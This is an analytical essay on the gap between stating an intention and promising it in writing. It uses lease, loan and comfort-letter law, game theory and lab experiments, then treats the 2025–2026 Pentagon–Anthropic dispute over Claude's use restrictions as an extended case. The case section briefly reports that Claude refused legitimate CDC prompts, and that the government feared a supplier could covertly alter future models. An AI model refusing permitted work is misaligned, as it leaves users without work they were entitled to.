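# Why a Party Refuses to Promise in Writing Not to Do What It Says It Does Not Intend

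## Stating an intention and refusing to promise it

In negotiations over leases, loans and supply contracts, one side often asks the other to rule something out. The other side replies that it has no intention of doing it, but declines to sign a clause that forbids it. The reply is a statement of intention, which reports what the party now plans and leaves it free to change that plan without breaking its word. The clause would be a promise. Philosophers, lawyers and economists have all written about this difference, which matters in practice because the refusal looks suspicious. A party that will never do X seems to lose nothing by promising not to do it, so a refusal seems to show that the party means to do X.

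Suppose a tenant tells her landlord that she does not plan to keep a dog, then asks him to strike the no-pets clause from her lease. Her request makes him wonder whether she plans to keep one after all. The stakes are larger when the clause is a use restriction, which forbids a buyer to use a product for a named purpose. According to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026), the Pentagon told the AI company Anthropic in early 2026 that the company's limits on fully autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance were "just not workable" and asked for "all lawful uses" instead.

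### The argument that a promise costs nothing

The landlord's suspicion has an argument behind it, which runs roughly like this:

1. If the party's statement is true, the party will never do X.
2. A promise not to do X takes away the freedom to do X and nothing else.
3. Losing a freedom that one will never use costs nothing.
4. So if the statement is true, the promise costs the party nothing.
5. Signing would bring the party some gain, because the other side wants the promise and will deal more readily with it.
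6. Nobody turns down a gain that costs nothing.
7. So if the party refuses to sign, its statement is false, and it means to do X.

The conclusion goes too far even if every step before it is correct. A tenant who thinks there is a one in fifty chance that she will get a dog would give something up by promising not to, yet she is telling the truth when she says she has no plans to get one. At most, the argument distinguishes people who are certain they will never do something from people who are not.

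It also rests on four premises that are not in the list. The first is that the party knows the future, because "I do not intend to" amounts to "I never will" only for someone who can foresee all the relevant circumstances. A tenant may sincerely plan in September not to keep a dog, then change that plan by April because their mother has moved into a care home and left a terrier behind.

The promise must also have no effect on any other deal. A single tenant rarely has to worry about this, but a company with many lenders or customers does. For example, a parent company may refuse to guarantee a subsidiary's bank loan because the guarantee has to appear in the parent's accounts, where it can make the parent's own borrowing harder. Wittuhn (1990), in *Kleinwort Benson Limited v. Malaysian Mining Corporation Berhad*, gives this as one of the main reasons for refusing, and warns against treating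 every company that refuses as "a potential rogue". *Reflections on Letters of Comfort* (1991) mentions that a parent may also refuse because it has already given another lender a pledge so broad that a new guarantee would seem to breach it.

The promise is also hard to word, because the clause must forbid X and nothing else, and everyone must agree on what X is. A "no pets" clause might or might not cover a goldfish or a friend's spaniel that stays for the weekend, and the landlord is the first to decide whether it does.

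Finally, the party that speaks today must be the one that acts later. The tenant will still be herself next year. A company may have a new board by then, and a government new ministers, so an official can describe her own plans with perfect honesty and know nothing about her successor's. Her signature would bind the successor all the same. (This is also one of the best reasons the other side has for wanting it.)

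If any of these premises fails, an honest party can have a reason to refuse. But a party with a hidden plan can give the same reasons, so they are not proof that a particular refusal is honest.

### The steps from an intention to a technical limit

A landlord who wants more than a remark can ask for, from weakest to strongest, a statement of intention, an internal policy, a promise, an enforceable clause, or a physical or technical limit.

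Even a statement of intention carries some duties. Owens (2006), in *A simple theory of promising*, imagines a man who decides on a Friday to join an anti-war demonstration the next day and tells a friend who has hired a coach. He must not mislead her about his plan or how likely he is to carry it out, and he must take reasonable steps to warn her if he changes his mind. He does not have to march. He can even tell her that it is sensible to count on him and add that he is not promising, and the second statement does not retract the first. On this account, the tenant can coherently mean what she said about the dog, expect the landlord to rely on it, and still decline to promise.

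American contract law makes a similar distinction. Section 2 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of the common law by the American Law Institute, is reprinted in Open Casebook's *Introduction*. It defines a promise as an expression of intention to do or not do a specified thing, made so that the person receiving it may justifiably understand that "a commitment has been made". A stated intention is therefore a promise only if the listener may justifiably take it as a commitment. Clark, in *Intention To Create Legal Relations*, describes an old case in which a father said that he would give a certain sum to whoever married his daughter with his consent. A man married her and sued for the money. He lost, because the court thought it unreasonable to bind the father by "general words spoken to excite suitors".

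An internal policy is a rule that an organisation sets for its own people. It is usually firmer than a plan, since staff act on it and changing it takes effort, but the organisation can change it without asking anyone outside. Kevin Ruud learned this after his employer, a building-supply chain in Minnesota, offered to transfer him from the store he managed to one that was losing money. He asked what would happen if the job did not work out, and the owner told him, "Good employees are taken care of." Ruud moved, the losses continued, and about sixteen months later the company removed him as manager and offered him three lesser jobs at lower pay. In *Ruud v. Great Plains Supply, Inc* (1995), the Supreme Court of Minnesota found that the owner had made only a general statement of policy and goodwill, too vague to count as an offer of permanent employment or as a clear promise.

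A party that makes a promise gives up the power to change course on its own. Giving timely warning is no longer enough, and the person who received the promise has to agree to release the party from it. To explain why words can bind someone this way, David Hume, in *Of the obligation of promises*, pointed to the penalty of losing people's trust. If the promise is an enforceable clause, the injured side can also go to court, though the party can still break the clause and pay damages.

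A physical or technical limit differs from a statement or a promise because it restricts what the party can do. For example, a customer renting a van can say that he never drives above 70 miles an hour, sign a clause promising not to, or accept a van with a speed limiter. Only the limiter frees the hire company from depending on his self-control, though the company then depends on nobody tampering with the device.

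The order is rough, because a clause that nobody can check may restrain a company less than an old policy its staff believe in.

The lower steps have finer gradations in comfort letters, which a parent company writes to a bank lending to its subsidiary, typically in place of a guarantee. Wittuhn sorts these letters by strength. In the weakest, the parent only confirms that it owns a stake in the borrower. In somewhat stronger letters, it adds that it does not intend to change that stake substantially. Wittuhn knew of no reported decision that gave legal effect to such a statement. In stronger letters, the parent describes a policy of seeing that the subsidiary's debts are paid, and in still stronger ones it undertakes to see that they are paid.

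A dispute over a £10 million loan concerned whether a company had given an undertaking or only described its policy. The bank Kleinwort Benson asked the Malaysia Mining Corporation to guarantee credit for its London subsidiary. The corporation replied that its policy was not to guarantee subsidiaries' debts, and offered a comfort letter instead. In the letter, it confirmed that it would not reduce its stake until the subsidiary had repaid the loan. It also wrote that "it is our policy" to ensure that the subsidiary could meet its liabilities to the bank. The tin market collapsed in 1985, the subsidiary failed with the whole £10 million drawn, and the parent declined to pay.

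The first judge, Hirst, read the policy paragraph as a promise and found for the bank. The Court of Appeal reversed him in 1989, in *Kleinwort Benson Ltd v Malaysia Mining Corporation*. Lord Justice Ralph Gibson held that the parent had stated its present policy but promised nothing about its future policy. *Reflections on Letters of Comfort* recounts that he thought both sides would have seen an undertaking to keep the policy for the life of the loan as "a radically different term" from the one they agreed. His reading drew support from the parent's earlier refusal to give a guarantee and from the contrast with the paragraph about the stake. Also in 1989, Rogers, a judge in New South Wales, declined to follow the ruling and treated rather similar words as a promise.

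### What words alone can convey

The landlord cannot see the tenant's real plans. Game theorists call such private facts about a party its *type*. Here the two types are a tenant who does not want a dog and a tenant who has ordered a puppy, and both can say that they have no plans to keep a dog. Their remark is *cheap talk*, which Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, defines as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable communication".

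Cheap talk can be informative. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) describe a firm, Rayco, that must choose one of two jobs for Sally. She is equally likely to have high or low ability, and only she knows which. In their first version, a high-ability Sally gets a payoff of 2 from the demanding job and 0 from the easy one, while a low-ability Sally gets 0 from the demanding job and 1 from the easy one. She has no reason to lie, so Rayco can ask her. But if a low-ability Sally also gets 2 from the demanding job instead of 0, perhaps because it pays better and nobody can monitor her work, she will claim high ability whatever the truth, and Rayco will learn nothing from the claim.

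How much the landlord can learn from the tenant's remark depends on the building. If the neighbours complain about every noise, a dog owner would be miserable there and has some reason to be frank. If it is the only cheap flat near a park, dog owners and other tenants alike will say they won't keep a dog. Even then, the landlord should probably not ignore the remark entirely, because people seem to lie less than the theory predicts, as Farrell and Rabin note.

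He would like a *credible commitment*, a promise he can believe because the person who made it either cannot break it or would suffer for doing so. A lease with a no-pets clause partly provides one. But any lease is an *incomplete contract*, meaning that it does not settle every possible case. Often nobody thought of the missing case, but sometimes the parties saw the gap and left it. *Reflections on Letters of Comfort* quotes the judge, Staughton, in an earlier comfort-letter case, *Chemco Leasing v. Rediffusion*. He remarked that business people who cannot agree on a point may choose equivocal words so that they can sign, and hope that the words never matter. In reality, he said, they intend the terms to mean whatever a judge or arbitrator decides.

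### When a party signs

A party signs when its gain from the deal outweighs the disadvantages of making the promise. The gain is the difference between what it gets by signing and what it expects to get by refusing. If the tenant would get the flat anyway, she gains nothing by signing, and even a slight disadvantage is enough to make her refuse.

The cost has three main parts. The party loses an option, a choice that it does not expect to use but might come to want. It sets a precedent, so that others can demand the same concession in later deals. And it takes on the risk of disputes over wording, in which the other side reads the clause to cover things that the party never meant to give up. In symbols, the party signs when

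$$G > qL + P + dD$$

where $G$ is the gain from signing, $q$ is the chance that the party will later want to do X, $L$ is what it loses if it then cannot, $P$ is the expected loss in other deals, $d$ is the chance of a dispute over wording and $D$ is what the dispute would cost. The no-cost argument amounts to setting $q$, $P$ and $d$ to zero. A change of decision-maker works mostly through $q$, since a tenant can answer for her own wishes better than a company's lawyer can answer for the next board's.

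Suppose the tenant sees a 10% chance that she will have to take in her mother's terrier, in which case the clause would force her to move at a cost of £3,000. She also sees a 5% chance of a £1,000 quarrel over visiting dogs, and she has no other leases to worry about. The expected cost of the promise is £300 plus £50, or £350. If refusing means losing the flat, and the flat is worth £600 more to her than the next best one, she signs. If a nearly identical flat is free across the road, and this one is worth only £200 more to her, she refuses, even though her plans about dogs are the same.

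A tenant who is certain to get a dog has $q = 1$ and faces a cost of £3,050, so she refuses in both cases if she expects to keep her word or expects the landlord to enforce the clause. If she thinks he will never find out, the clause costs her very little and she may sign it. So both signing and refusing are imperfect evidence of a tenant's intentions.

Refusing also has a disadvantage, because other people draw conclusions from it. The landlord may ask for a larger deposit or choose another applicant, and either response makes refusal less attractive and so raises $G$. In the *Kleinwort Benson* case, the bank accepted the letter in place of a guarantee on condition that it earned more on the loan. The judgment that Wittuhn quotes mentions an extra commission of one-eighth of one percent, which is £12,500 on £10 million. The Court of Appeal later read the letter's policy paragraph as carrying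 no legal liability. If the whole letter carried none, and a guarantee would have exposed the parent to the full £10 million, then the commission was worth paying, even for a parent that was not planning a default, as soon as the chance of the subsidiary's collapse over the period the commission covered rose above one in 800.

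## The Pentagon and Anthropic, 2025 to 2026

In February 2026, the US Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, said it did not want to do two things with Anthropic's AI model, Claude, but refused to sign a contract that ruled them out. Its dispute with the company reached two federal courts, so many of the emails, drafts and memos behind it are now in court records.

### A contract with two restrictions

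Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the early history, most of it undisputed, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. In July 2025, its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million, to bring AI into the Pentagon's work.

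The companies that ran the platforms had agreed to a usage policy. It was looser than the policy for Anthropic's commercial customers and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas described how Claude might wage such warfare by identifying a military target, determining that it met the conditions for an attack and launching the strike, all on its own.

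Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these restrictions on Claude Gov. It could not see the department's prompts, or alter or shut down a model that the department was already running, so it had to rely on the department to comply. The restrictions did not seem to trouble the department at first. While they were in force, its counterintelligence and security agency granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

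In autumn 2025, the two sides began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, one of the department's own platforms. The department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept an "all lawful uses" clause, which would let the department and its contractors use Claude for anything the law permits. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

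### Three months of emails

From December 4, 2025 to March 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, traded emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering. The district court record contains Amodei's reasons for each restriction. On surveillance, he argued that AI enables things lawmakers did not have in mind when they wrote the existing law, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. If he was right, a clause that allowed all lawful uses would give people less protection where the law was out of date. On autonomous warfare, he argued that Claude could not yet do it reliably and that a mistake could be grave.

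A better model could remove the objection about reliability, but the objection to surveillance would last until the law changed. Anthropic also said that giving up the limits would contradict its values and erode its founding purpose, an objection that neither change would remove.

Michael asked Anthropic to trust the department and its "principle of all lawful use cases". He had limited room to concede, because on January 9 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had ordered that all the department's AI contracts include an "any lawful use" term. Amodei offered more than once to help the department move to another supplier if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one.

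Lin described the private negotiations as consistently respectful, but both sides were also arguing in public. In January, Amodei published a long essay that called for "bright red lines" against some uses of AI by democratic governments, and news outlets reported that Hegseth had said the department would not employ models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

The department also complained about an incident that month. Michael said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. News reports linked the incident to the contractor Palantir and to the US operation of January 3 that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Lin noted that the department's record did not show whether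 the executive was worried about Claude's abilities, the legality or morality of using it, or something else. Before the department took any action, Amodei told it that Anthropic did not object to the use.

Amodei and Hegseth met on February 24. Anthropic's head of policy, who was there, later gave the court an account that the government did not dispute. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the department had many other vendors, none of whom had raised these concerns or would ever hold a veto over it. He said that if Anthropic did not accept "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m. on February 27, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier on national security grounds. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.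 Lin later pointed out that the two threats rested on opposite views of the company, as a danger to national security and as essential to it.

### What the department said and what it would not sign

On February 26, the day before the deadline, the department's spokesperson, Sean Parnell, said that the department "has no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans", and added that this was illegal. He said it also did not want to use AI to develop "autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement", as quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. This was a statement of intention, and its wording on weapons differed slightly from the restriction Anthropic wanted. Parnell spoke of *developing* such weapons with AI, whereas Anthropic wanted to rule out the use of Claude in autonomous warfare.

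Michael told CBS News why the department would not put this into a contract. He argued that the law and the department's own policies already forbade the uses that worried Anthropic, and that at some point people have to trust the military to do the right thing. He also said that the department had to prepare for what China was doing, so it would never promise "in writing to a company" that it would not be able to defend itself.

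The arguments about existing law and about China are hard to combine. A promise to avoid a use gives up nothing if the law will always forbid that use. But if competition with China might one day make the department want it, the promise gives up something real, and present law and policy are less reassuring because the government could change them for the same reason. The most charitable reading is that Michael meant the department could not do these things now and did not plan to, but would not let a supplier decide what it could do if circumstances changed. That position is coherent and could be entirely honest, but in taking it he would be conceding most of what Anthropic was worried about.

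Michael told CBS that the department was willing to acknowledge in writing the laws that restrict military surveillance of Americans and its existing policies on autonomous weapons. It had also invited Anthropic to take part in its AI ethics board. Anthropic replied that the latest draft made almost no progress on surveillance or autonomous weapons, and that the apparent compromises came with legal language that would let the department disregard the safeguards "at will".

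The offer resembles the Malaysia Mining Corporation's letter to Kleinwort Benson, in which the company described its policy without promising to keep it. Anthropic wanted a clause that would still bind the department if the policy changed. Amodei published his refusal on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but argued that a few uses of AI could undermine democratic values or were beyond what the technology could safely do.

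Amodei also said that he had no evidence that anyone had reached either limit. Anthropic could therefore argue that the restrictions had not yet hindered the department, and the department could reply that Anthropic was risking a national security contract over things that nobody had tried to do. The two positions were somewhat symmetrical, since Anthropic was refusing to grant a permission that the department said it did not want to use.

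### The designation and the email of March 4

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Department of War and some others. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. He also said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, a ban that would have covered work unrelated to defence. Within hours, Anthropic's rival OpenAI announced its own deal with the department.

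Michael gave the formal reasons afterwards, in a four-page memo that he signed on March 2 and that Lin quoted at length. He argued that what had been "a potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" with Anthropic had become an unacceptable threat. He wrote that Anthropic had insisted on terms stricter than the law, asked for an approval role in operational decisions, used the negotiations for publicity, and questioned the use of Claude during active operations. Michael later said that the "approval role" referred to a December meeting where Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call them for an exception to a restriction. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy.

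Hegseth made the formal determination on March 3, and Anthropic received notice on March 4. That morning, Michael sent Amodei updated contract language. He wrote that he had reviewed Anthropic's last draft with the department's lawyers, and added, "I think we are very close here."

Lin thought this email was hard to reconcile with a memo that had called Anthropic "hostile" two days earlier. If Michael meant what he wrote, the department could nearly accept some wording on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and its position was less absolute than he had made it sound on CBS. But the email alone does not show which side had moved, and two parties can be very close on a contract and still disagree over a single phrase.

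Anthropic could lose much more than the $200 million agreement. It estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, because other contractors would stop using Claude too.

### The judgment for Anthropic

Hegseth had made two designations, each under a different law. Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it so as to disrupt or deny its use. Challenges under the 2018 law must be filed directly in the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, so on March 9 Anthropic filed one case there and another in the federal district court in San Francisco, where Lin sits.

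Lin provisionally blocked the government's measures on March 26. On August 27, she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for protected speech, and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. She also held that the designation violated section 3252 and was "arbitrary and capricious", the legal term for a decision without an adequate basis.

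By then, the government had largely abandoned its claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude while the military was using it. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect. In Lin's view, the only remaining objection specific to Anthropic was that the department could no longer trust it. The department's explanation for this relied heavily on Anthropic's public statements. Lin also thought that the March 4 email and the government's later talks with Anthropic about using its newer model, Mythos, were inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage.

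The government argued that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the clause quietly. Lin was not persuaded, partly because the government's lawyers also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model to suit its own moral views, whatever rights the department had under the contract. If the department feared this, Anthropic could not have removed that fear by signing.

Lin wrote that the department was free to choose its own AI supplier. The judgment did not require it to buy Claude or to accept Anthropic's terms.

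### The ruling for the department

The D.C. Circuit had refused on April 8 to suspend the other designation while it heard the case. The judges weighed the financial risk to one company against having courts manage how the department obtains vital AI during an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25, the court ruled 2–1 for the department, in an opinion written by Katsas and joined by Judge Neomi Rao.

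The majority said the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk under the 2018 law. Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into Claude, and Katsas wrote that these restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. The dispute over the operation abroad had also left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed. The majority considered Anthropic's good intentions irrelevant. Bot Mutiny quotes the opinion as saying that the legal definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

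Some of these refusals have little bearing on the two contractual restrictions. In arguments before Lin, the government repeatedly cited a 2025 case in which Claude refused prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The case supports the majority's broader point that an AI company's training choices can hinder government users, but it does not contradict Amodei's statement that he had no evidence of anyone reaching the limits on surveillance or autonomous warfare.

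Anthropic argued that it has no back door or remote "kill switch" for a model already in use. The majority replied that the department will need new versions of Claude, and that Anthropic shapes each one's behaviour through training. This is probably the department's best technical argument, because it would apply even to a supplier that never touched a deployed model. Lin had noted in the California case that the department and outside cloud providers test every new version before approving it, which may answer this argument. She found nothing in the department's record to explain why those tests would fail to catch a problem.

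The law also requires that no less intrusive measure be reasonably available. The majority accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" and did not have to examine every contractor's use of Claude. It also rejected Anthropic's complaint about the lack of advance notice, because the company had been able to respond later and had not changed Hegseth's mind.

On free speech, the two courts drew opposite conclusions from much the same events. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints the passage in which Katsas noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and that the department had nevertheless given it a large contract. Because the department acted only when Anthropic refused the "all lawful uses" clause, he concluded that the refusal was the cause. Lin had emphasised that the restrictions were in force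 for two years without any sign of distrust, and that the punishment came the day after Amodei publicly criticised the government's position. The timing fits both accounts, because Amodei's statement of February 26 was both a refusal and a public criticism.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). In her dissent, she interpreted "manipulate" alongside nearby words in the statute, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it covers only subversive and deceptive acts. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. She warned that, under the majority's reading, any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Because she thought the law did not authorise the designation,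 she did not address the question of free speech.

### Where the litigation stands

The rulings can coexist because they concern different designations. The majority in Washington said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. Lin's judgment set aside the designation under section 3252, while the one under the 2018 law remains in force.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for a rehearing, either by the same three judges or by the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the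 full court would probably take the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and Anthropic could still lose at a rehearing.

In California, the government had already appealed Lin's provisional March order, and both sides had agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. After the August judgment, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that observers expected the government to appeal again.

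Lin asked whether the government had punished Anthropic lawfully, and the D.C. Circuit asked whether the 2018 law and the Constitution allowed the department to exclude it. Neither court decided whether the two restrictions were wise. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed the only outside brief on the department's side in Washington, made the policy argument for the department more directly. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses. His argument is about who should decide on such uses, so it would apply equally to a restriction that everybody thought sensible.

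### The department's reasons and the costs of promising

The department's stated reasons fit the costs in the first section's formula unevenly:

- Michael's point about China concerns the lost option, $qL$. The department might come to want a use that it does not want now, and the loss from being unable to defend the country could be very large even if the chance is small.
- Hegseth's complaint about a "veto" is partly about the lost option and partly about disputes, $dD$. A use restriction gives the supplier grounds to object whenever the two sides disagree about what it covers.
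- The worry that Claude might not perform during an operation also belongs to $dD$. A quarrel over wording costs far more in the middle of a military operation than in an office.
- Hegseth's order to put the same term into every AI contract suggests a concern about precedent, $P$, because an exception for Anthropic would give other suppliers something to ask for. His remark about other vendors mainly reduces the gain from signing, $G$, since a department that can buy elsewhere has less need of a deal with Anthropic.
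- The claim that law and policy already forbid both uses does not identify a cost. If anything, it makes the promise cheaper, unless the department expects the law or its policy to change, in which case the cost is again a lost option.
- The appeal to trust does not identify a cost either. It is a reason for Anthropic to accept the statement of intention without a promise.

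## What a written promise adds to a statement of intention

When Sean Parnell said that the Department of War had no interest in the mass surveillance of Americans, Anthropic still wanted a written promise rather than sign on his word. Anthropic could have wanted one even if it believed him, because a written promise can do several things that a true statement about present plans cannot.

### The power to bind oneself

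The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account of commitment in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he looked back on the book and quoted its central idea, that the power to constrain an opponent "may depend on the power to bind oneself". An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so its enemy knows it will fight.

The same idea explains why people want to be able to make promises. In one of the book's examples, a kidnapper wants to free his victim but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim would gladly promise to keep quiet, and might mean it, but nothing would hold him to the promise once he was free. Schelling suggests that the victim could make himself more vulnerable by confessing to something disgraceful, which may save his life because the kidnapper could then ruin him if he talked.

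Schelling makes a similar point about companies, whose legal privileges include the right to be sued. A company that nobody could sue would find it hard to borrow money or sign contracts.

### A plan that changes when the time comes

A party may need to bind itself even if it is honest and known to be. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that the best plan today may stop being the best when the time comes to carry it out. Economists call this *time inconsistency*, and the committee for Kydland and Prescott's Nobel Prize (2004) called it the paper's key insight.

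In one example, a government would prefer that nobody build houses on a floodplain, so it says it will not pay for flood defences there. But people can see that once the houses exist, protecting them will be better than letting them flood, so they build, and the government pays for the defences. It may have been sincere when it said it would not. A law against building there would have helped where a more emphatic announcement would not.

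A sale can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a supplier first decides whether to sell a product, and the buyer then decides how to use it. The supplier earns $10 million from the sale but loses $40 million if the buyer uses the product for X, perhaps because the supplier's staff and other customers leave. The buyer gains $15 million from ordinary uses. It does not plan to do X, but there is a 30% chance that events will make X worth another $20 million to it.

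Without a clause, the supplier's expected loss is 30% of $40 million, or $12 million. That is more than it would earn, so it does not sell, and both sides get nothing. If the buyer can bind itself not to do X, the sale goes ahead, and the supplier gains $10 million and the buyer $15 million. The buyer therefore wants to be bound in the first period, but in the second it already has the product and would rather be free if X has become attractive.

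A statement of intention does not solve this problem. Even if the buyer says it has no plans to do X and the supplier believes it, the sale still fails because both sides know about the 30%.

The example also depends on the buyer needing this supplier. If a rival sells an equally good product without the clause, the buyer can expect $15 million from ordinary uses plus $6 million from the chance of doing X, so it has no reason to accept the clause.

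### Tying hands and sinking costs

Parties can try to make themselves believable in other ways. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two kinds of costly signal that political leaders send. Leaders *tie their hands* when they do something that will hurt them later only if they fail to follow through, such as making a public commitment that voters will punish them for breaking. They *sink costs* when they spend something now that they will not get back whether or not they follow through, for example by mobilising troops.

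In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. Fearon acknowledged that the logic ruling out bluffing in the model does not seem to hold in every real case.

A use restriction ties the buyer's hands. The buyer loses little if it never wants to do X, and more if it wants to do X and either holds back or breaks its word. A department that spent $5 million on an AI ethics office would instead be incurring a sunk cost, which might show that its present leaders care about ethics but would leave X just as tempting in the second period. In the sale example, a clause can lower the chance of X, while the ethics office helps only if it convinces the supplier that the real chance was below 30% all along. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, notes that scholars of international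 relations often confused commitment with signalling before Fearon separated them.

### What promises do in the laboratory

The theory so far assumes that people keep a promise only when they would lose something by breaking it. Experiments suggest that many people keep promises even when nobody could catch them breaking one.

In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) had students in California play a game in anonymous pairs. Player A could opt out, which gave both players $5. If A opted in, player B could either take $14 and leave A with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that gave A $12 unless it came up 1. If A got nothing, A could not tell whether B had taken the $14 or rolled a 1. In theory, a selfish B takes the $14, and an A who expects this opts out.

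The share of Bs who chose to roll rose from 44% (20 of 45) when the players could not communicate to 67% (28 of 42) when B could first send A a written note. The share of pairs in which A opted in and B rolled rose from 20% to 50%. Notes from A to B made no significant difference. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports statistically indistinguishable results from a double-blind repeat of the experiment, so the Bs were probably not just trying to impress the experimenters.

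Charness and Dufwenberg also ran the game with $7 each for opting out. Across both versions, 79% of the Bs who wrote a promise rolled, compared with 33% of those who could have written one but did not. This gap is harder to interpret because people who already planned to roll may have been more willing to promise. The researchers also counted any statement of intent as a promise, so their figures cannot show whether promising does more than stating an intention.

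Schütte and Thoma (2014), in *Promises and Image Concerns*, come closer to answering that. In their version of the game, played in Munich, B chose one of three fixed messages: "I promise to choose Roll", "I will choose Roll", or a greeting. Of the 34 who promised, 26 (77%) rolled. Only 5 of the 19 who stated an intention rolled (26%), not much above the rate for those who sent the greeting (3 of 18, or 17%). The As seemed to trust promises and intentions about equally.

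In another version, B could promise or send a greeting but could not state an intention. More Bs then promised, and 67% of all Bs rolled, compared with 48% when B could state an intention.

These numbers are small, and the Bs chose their own messages. People who had already decided to take the money may have preferred "I will" because going back on it felt less like lying than breaking a promise would. A supplier might have a similar fear about a buyer who will state an intention but not promise. However, the game doesn't cover an honest buyer that might change its mind, because nothing happened between the message and the choice to give anyone a reason to. Going back on a stated intention in the Munich game therefore looks worse than a government doing so after two years and a war.

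People might keep promises because they gave their word, or because they dislike disappointing someone who is counting on them. Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, separated these motives with 192 students in Jena, Germany. Students exchanged messages in pairs, and a computer then picked one of each pair to make the same choice as B, with payoffs in euros. In half the pairs, the computer first replaced the other student with someone from a different pair. The chooser knew about the switch and could read the newcomer's earlier messages, but the newcomer did not know. A newcomer might therefore be counting on a promise that someone else had made.

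Students who had promised to roll did so 73% of the time when they kept the same partner, but 54% of the time when they were switched to a new partner who had received a promise from someone else. They rolled about as often (52%) when the new partner had received no promise. Yet they thought new partners with a promise expected a roll nearly as strongly as their original partners did. They seem to have cared more about keeping their own word than about the other person's expectations.

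One limitation is that the recipients in this game had no decision to make. People might take another person's promise more seriously if the recipient had trusted someone enough to turn down a safe $5.

### Promises that outlast the official

Vanberg's result is discouraging for anyone who relies on an official's personal assurance, because the official may have left by the time the assurance matters. A new under secretary might feel more bound by a predecessor's word than a student in the experiment felt by a stranger's, since both officials speak for the same department. But the experiment gives little reason to expect that.

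Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, discuss a larger version of this problem, which is how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use a decisive lead in AI to threaten their survival. The people in charge of a state change, and so do the aims of those who stay, but standard models of signalling assume that a state's type is fixed. Patell and Guest call this the *type shift* problem. A signal can accurately reveal a government's present aims and still be a poor guide to its aims in five years.

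They also describe a *power shift* problem, in which a cost that seems large today becomes small compared with what the state could later gain by breaking its word. For example, a promise to pay $10 million for a breach would not reassure anyone if the breach might one day be worth $1 billion.

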